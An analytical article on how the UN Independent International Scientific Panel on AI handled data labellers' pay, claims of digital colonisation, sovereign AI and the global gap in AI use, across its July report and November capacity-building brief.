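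This criticism is strongest against the credits, which companies already use to win customers. Rwanda, for example, gets them from Anthropic. It is weaker against the fund, which the panel mentioned in one cautious sentence. The panel also has no mandate to prescribe a redistribution of control, and McNeil accepts that the UN could not impose one. His point about exclusion matters most for Dieng's argument. A labeller in Nairobi already works in the AI economy, so she is not excluded from it, and Dieng's complaint is about the terms on which she takes part.

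The panel did say that AI works best when people design it for local conditions. In its main comparison between a local and a foreign product, the local one, an assistant in a national health app, was more accurate. The panel did not name the assistant, but it cited a magazine article about one from the health business of Sber, Russia's largest bank, which the state controls. Russia has companies that train their own large language models, so the result is weak evidence of what Senegal could build. In February, Ukraine had objected to the Russian nominee's links with a leading state-owned bank. If the assistant was Sber's, the panel should have told readers whose product it was praising.

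### Labellers and African data in the July report

The panel and Dieng have different ideas of what goes into AI. In its preliminary report, the panel lists computing power, data and engineering talent as the main inputs, but not labelling, and says a few firms in a few countries hold most of all three. The panel counts data by where companies store it, while Dieng is thinking of the people it comes from. Both can be right, because a recording of a Kenyan's voice may be stored on a server in California. But the panel's way of counting makes Africa look as if it is missing out on AI, when part of Dieng's point is that Africans are already helping to make it.

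The panel mentioned annotation by name only once, in a list of seven areas where it could not yet draw confident conclusions. One of these areas is the global supply chain, which runs from mining and chip manufacture through data collection and annotation to the disposal of old hardware. The panel said "further investigation is needed" to understand the supply chain's full impacts.

Elsewhere it described a technical trend: good human-labelled data are becoming a bottleneck, and developers are turning to synthetic data and automated feedback. The panel did not consider that this could mean less work for labellers, or better-paid work on the tasks that software can't check.

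The panel's chapter on the economy is about people whose jobs AI may change, such as young Americans in exposed occupations, rather than people who help make AI, such as labellers. But the panel called distribution the "unresolved core question" and asked who captures the surplus. This is Dieng's complaint in economic terms, and a full answer would have to include the labellers' share.

The panel also did not address payment for data. It discussed data collection chiefly as a threat to privacy, and mentioned copyright in training data only to say that governments should clarify the law if they want private investment. A privacy law might let a Kenyan refuse to hand over a voice recording, but it would not entitle her to a share of what a company earned from it.

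The words "colonial" and "colonisation" do not appear in the report's text. The closest match is in the bibliography, which lists a 2024 article by Salvador Regilme called "Artificial Intelligence Colonialism", with "Labor Exploitation" in its subtitle. The panel cited the article twice, first on the environmental and socioeconomic harm that AI does in the Global South, and then on the risks of relying on foreign software. The other two works it cited on foreign software are about water use and critical minerals, judging by their titles, so they are odd support for that point. The panel had at least one source on labour exploitation but used it mainly for other purposes.

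### Why the panel made no finding on pay

According to the United Nations, the panel worked for only about three months before the report, meeting once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Its members said they focused on some of the most pressing issues and did not aim to cover everything. A subject's absence from the report is therefore weak evidence that anyone rejected it.

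The report also represents "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Dieng could therefore put her name to it without withdrawing her charge, and the absence of the word "colonisation" does not mean that the other 39 members disagree with her. They may well have avoided the word because they needed agreement on a panel that includes Americans, Chinese and Russians, as well as employees of Microsoft and Google.

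The need for consensus explains the missing wages less well. The members agreed that concentrated AI could enable "authoritarian capture". They also cited "Technofascism", an article by one of their own number, the Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, though again the provocative word appears only in the bibliography. They seem willing to make strong claims in neutral wording, and a wage of $1.32 an hour can be reported neutrally.

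The panel's mandate does not explain the gap either, because it rules out policy prescriptions but not figures on what Kenyans earn. The panel also did not follow the rule against prescriptions very strictly. It wrote, for example, that companies need legal incentives to develop safer chatbots.

A better reason is that the evidence is limited. The panel said most research on AI's economic effects comes from rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, so policies that rely on it may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. WageIndicator's survey of Kenyan data workers had only 57 respondents and came out in June, when the panel must have been finishing its report.

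But the panel used thin evidence on other subjects. In discussing chatbots and suicide, it drew on lawsuit allegations and a mother's testimony to the US Congress, and said clearly what they were. It could have treated the Kenyan cases against Meta and Sama the same way. TIME's report on OpenAI's labellers had been public for more than three years, and Kenyan judges had already ruled that the workers could sue.

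The choice of rapporteurs may also have affected what the report covered. Nine UN officials served in that role, from the bodies responsible for telecommunications, culture and education, human rights, industrial development and peacekeeping. None came from the International Labour Organization, which had just adopted a treaty covering data work. A labour specialist would probably have asked why a report on AI and jobs had so little about the jobs AI companies create in Nairobi.

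The short timetable and the lack of good surveys probably explain most of the silence on pay. Given those limits, a cautious paragraph that stated the uncertainties would have been better than leaving pay out.

### The November brief on capacity-building

The panel released its second thematic brief shortly before the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which Barbados and the UN hosted on 23 November. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel said countries can use existing AI systems, run or adapt open models, or build their own, and should choose based on the problem, the resources available and national priorities. Tadesse had told UN News almost exactly the same thing in September. The panel's position allows for Dieng's local systems but does not make them the goal.

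The panel also said that task-specific applications had already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture, according to a UN Innovation Network summary, the *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. But access to AI does not guarantee that a country will benefit. Models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and in some of them users can get round the safeguards more easily. The panel suggested that countries build test sets with native speakers so they can check models for themselves. It gave examples of national training programmes, shared computing and language resources developed by local teams.

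By adapting open-weight models or building narrow systems, the panel said, countries can achieve "sovereign AI". The phrase usually means AI that a country controls, and the panel's July report suggests that adaptation delivers only part of this. In July it rated how much control outsiders have over different kinds of model:

| Kind of model | What the developer shares | Outsiders' control |
|---|---|---|
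| Proprietary | Nothing substantial | None |
| Open-weight | The final weights | Medium |
| Open-source | The weights and some of what is needed to reproduce them, such as training data | Medium to high |
| Open development | The whole process | Maximum |

A country that adapts an open-weight model therefore gets "medium" control by the panel's standard. That may be enough for a crop-disease app, but it gives a health service only modest sovereignty, because the service might need to know what data the model was trained on.

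The panel's advice on computing has also shifted. In July it said countries increasingly need computing power within their borders for autonomy, leverage and national security. In November, Xinhua reported, it said teams could adapt language models at modest cost with "open models, rented compute and curated local data". The two statements are compatible if a country rents chips abroad to train a small model and then runs it on machines at home. AfriqueLLM's training costs suggest that this is affordable. But if the country also rents the machines that run the finished model, their owner could cut off the service, which is what worried the panel in July.

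### Data as the scarcest investment

The panel said that data and the rules for managing them have the "highest reuse value" of anything a country can invest in, but attract the least investment. The same transcribed Hausa recordings can train a telephone assistant this year, test a foreign chatbot next year and help adapt a better open model the year after. Chips, by contrast, wear out or become obsolete. The panel's view seems right for African languages, since Yu and colleagues found so little text in languages such as Tswana and Oromo.

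Most of the money spent on data goes to the people who record, transcribe, label and check it. A test set for Dinka, for example, needs Dinka speakers. A government that took up the panel's suggestion would be hiring data workers, perhaps through the same outsourcing firms that work for American companies. It could set a good example by paying them enough to live on.

Neither UNIN nor Xinhua mentions what such workers should earn, or whether foreign companies should pay for African data. A government could therefore do everything in those summaries and still treat its labellers badly. That would not be digital colonisation by Dieng's definition, because no foreign firm would be involved.

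The rules for managing data matter to Dieng's second complaint, which supports charging foreign developers. The panel's remark about reuse instead supports sharing data widely. The Esethu licence for isiXhosa recordings tries to do both.

### The gap in use

Between April and June 2026, 28.8 per cent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 16.2 per cent in the Global South. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) took these figures for the brief from Morocco World News. About two billion people, 24 per cent of the world's population, were still offline.

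Lack of internet access could explain up to about half of the gap. If nearly all the world's offline people live in the Global South, they make up about 28 per cent of its roughly seven billion people. Generative AI would then reach about 22 or 23 per cent of those online, which leaves a gap of around six points instead of nearly 13. The true effect of being offline is probably smaller, because people of working age are more likely to be online than children or the very old. Prices, skills and poor performance in local languages presumably account for much of the rest.

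The average for the Global South also hides large differences. It combines Brazil and India, where many people use AI, with African countries where most people are not yet online. If Africans closed the gap by signing up for American chatbots, their access would improve, but they would depend more on foreign suppliers and have less of what the panel called practical control.

Boechat also reported that the panel advises governments to test models in local languages and dialects before using them in public services. According to OECD figures in the same article, 83 per cent of the organisation's member countries have a body responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39 per cent require a risk assessment before deployment. A health ministry in Malawi that tested a chatbot properly in Chichewa would be more careful than many richer governments are required to be.

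According to Boechat's opening, the panel urged countries to build systems that suit their needs "rather than rely mainly on advanced foreign technologies". This goes further than the passages Xinhua quoted, which accept using existing systems as one route. Boechat's coverage, like Brandcom's article in April, made the panel's position sound closer to Dieng's than it was.

The article's Moroccan example is more complicated than its headline. In September, Morocco's digital ministry and Mistral AI announced two tools that recognise Arabic dialects, including Moroccan Darija. Mistral is French, and France once ruled most of Morocco. For Moroccans who speak Darija, a tool that recognises it is clearly better than one that doesn't. Whether it gives Morocco any sovereignty depends on who holds the model's weights and what happens when the contract ends.

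### Priorities, donors and employers

The panel's first thematic brief, in September, was about an AI security incident, and its second was about capacity-building. In July the panel had named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments as possible subjects, along with AI in space, quantum technology, the courts and financial markets. Neither of the first two briefs covered a subject on that list, so the list is clearly flexible, but it did not include the people who label data either.

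Many developing countries had reason to welcome the second brief. In February the Group of 77 had asked for fair inclusion, and China had wanted capacity-building to be a core issue for the panel. In April the South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental research organisation for developing countries, highlighted the part of the panel's mandate on "informing and improving capacity-building efforts". It hoped the panel would help all countries "engage with AI on an equal footing".

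These requests covered what countries lack but not what companies pay. Some governments also have a motive to avoid the issue of pay because they are competing for the same outsourcing contracts, as President Ruto's promise to shield Sama from lawsuits suggests. If the panel takes its topics mainly from governments, it may hear much more about data centres than about labellers.

The panel's money comes mostly from rich countries. Its secretariat thanked the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation set up by eBay's founder, for financial and in-kind support. It said the panel could not have done its work without them, but did not say how much each had given. The list includes no African governments or AI companies.

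There is no sign that these donors kept labellers' pay out of the report. Germany's own development agency, GIZ, publicly lists low pay and trauma among the hazards of data work. The panel also has some protection, because its members promise not to take instructions from any government and the editors provided by the United Nations University answer to the panel on content. The larger risk is that the money is voluntary, so a donor that disliked a future report could stop paying.

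Employers may matter more than donors. The report lists each member's nationality but not where they work, so Tadesse appears under Ethiopia and Joëlle Barral under France, with no mention of Microsoft or Google DeepMind. Members have to declare their interests, but readers judging how the report treats large technology companies would find members' employers more useful than their nationalities.

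### From Geneva to New York

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* five days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which governments held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The report's web page offers the full text in English and French, and an executive summary in all six official UN languages. Delegates who relied on Arabic or Spanish therefore had only the summary, which does not mention annotation.

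At the launch, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, Amandeep Singh Gill, said AI could "leave communities dependent on systems built without them in mind", according to a United Nations press release. Dieng made a similar point about Western data. Gill, who also coordinates the panel's secretariat, added that the report's findings were "independently verified". That overstates what the panel did, because its job is to assess existing research and it did not repeat the studies it cited.

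Three weeks before the report appeared, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, described the panel's basic difficulty in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He wrote that bodies linking science and policy depend on a "fragile equilibrium". Governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. He argued that climate and biodiversity science show that the right balance can lead to collective action, and that without it such institutions lose authority and decline.

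Dieng's accusation makes this balance harder to keep. The United States voted against the panel's members and called the panel an overreach, and a report that accused American companies of colonisation would confirm American suspicions. But the panel also needs the trust of countries whose citizens do the labelling. If it keeps treating their work as a gap in the evidence, people there may conclude that it studies only the problems rich countries care about. The panel could avoid much of this difficulty by reporting wages, contract terms and court rulings, and letting others decide what to call them.

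The panel's next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that the Dialogue's new co-chairs use the panel's work as a "trusted scientific compass" when they plan the meeting. If they do, labellers' pay will be less likely to reach the agenda than subjects the panel has covered.

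Governments can still change that. The panel has said it will take account of what they decided in Geneva and is ready to take on new tasks from them. Kenya or the Group of 77 could ask it to expand its brief mention of the AI supply chain in July into a full study of who does the work, where, and what they earn.
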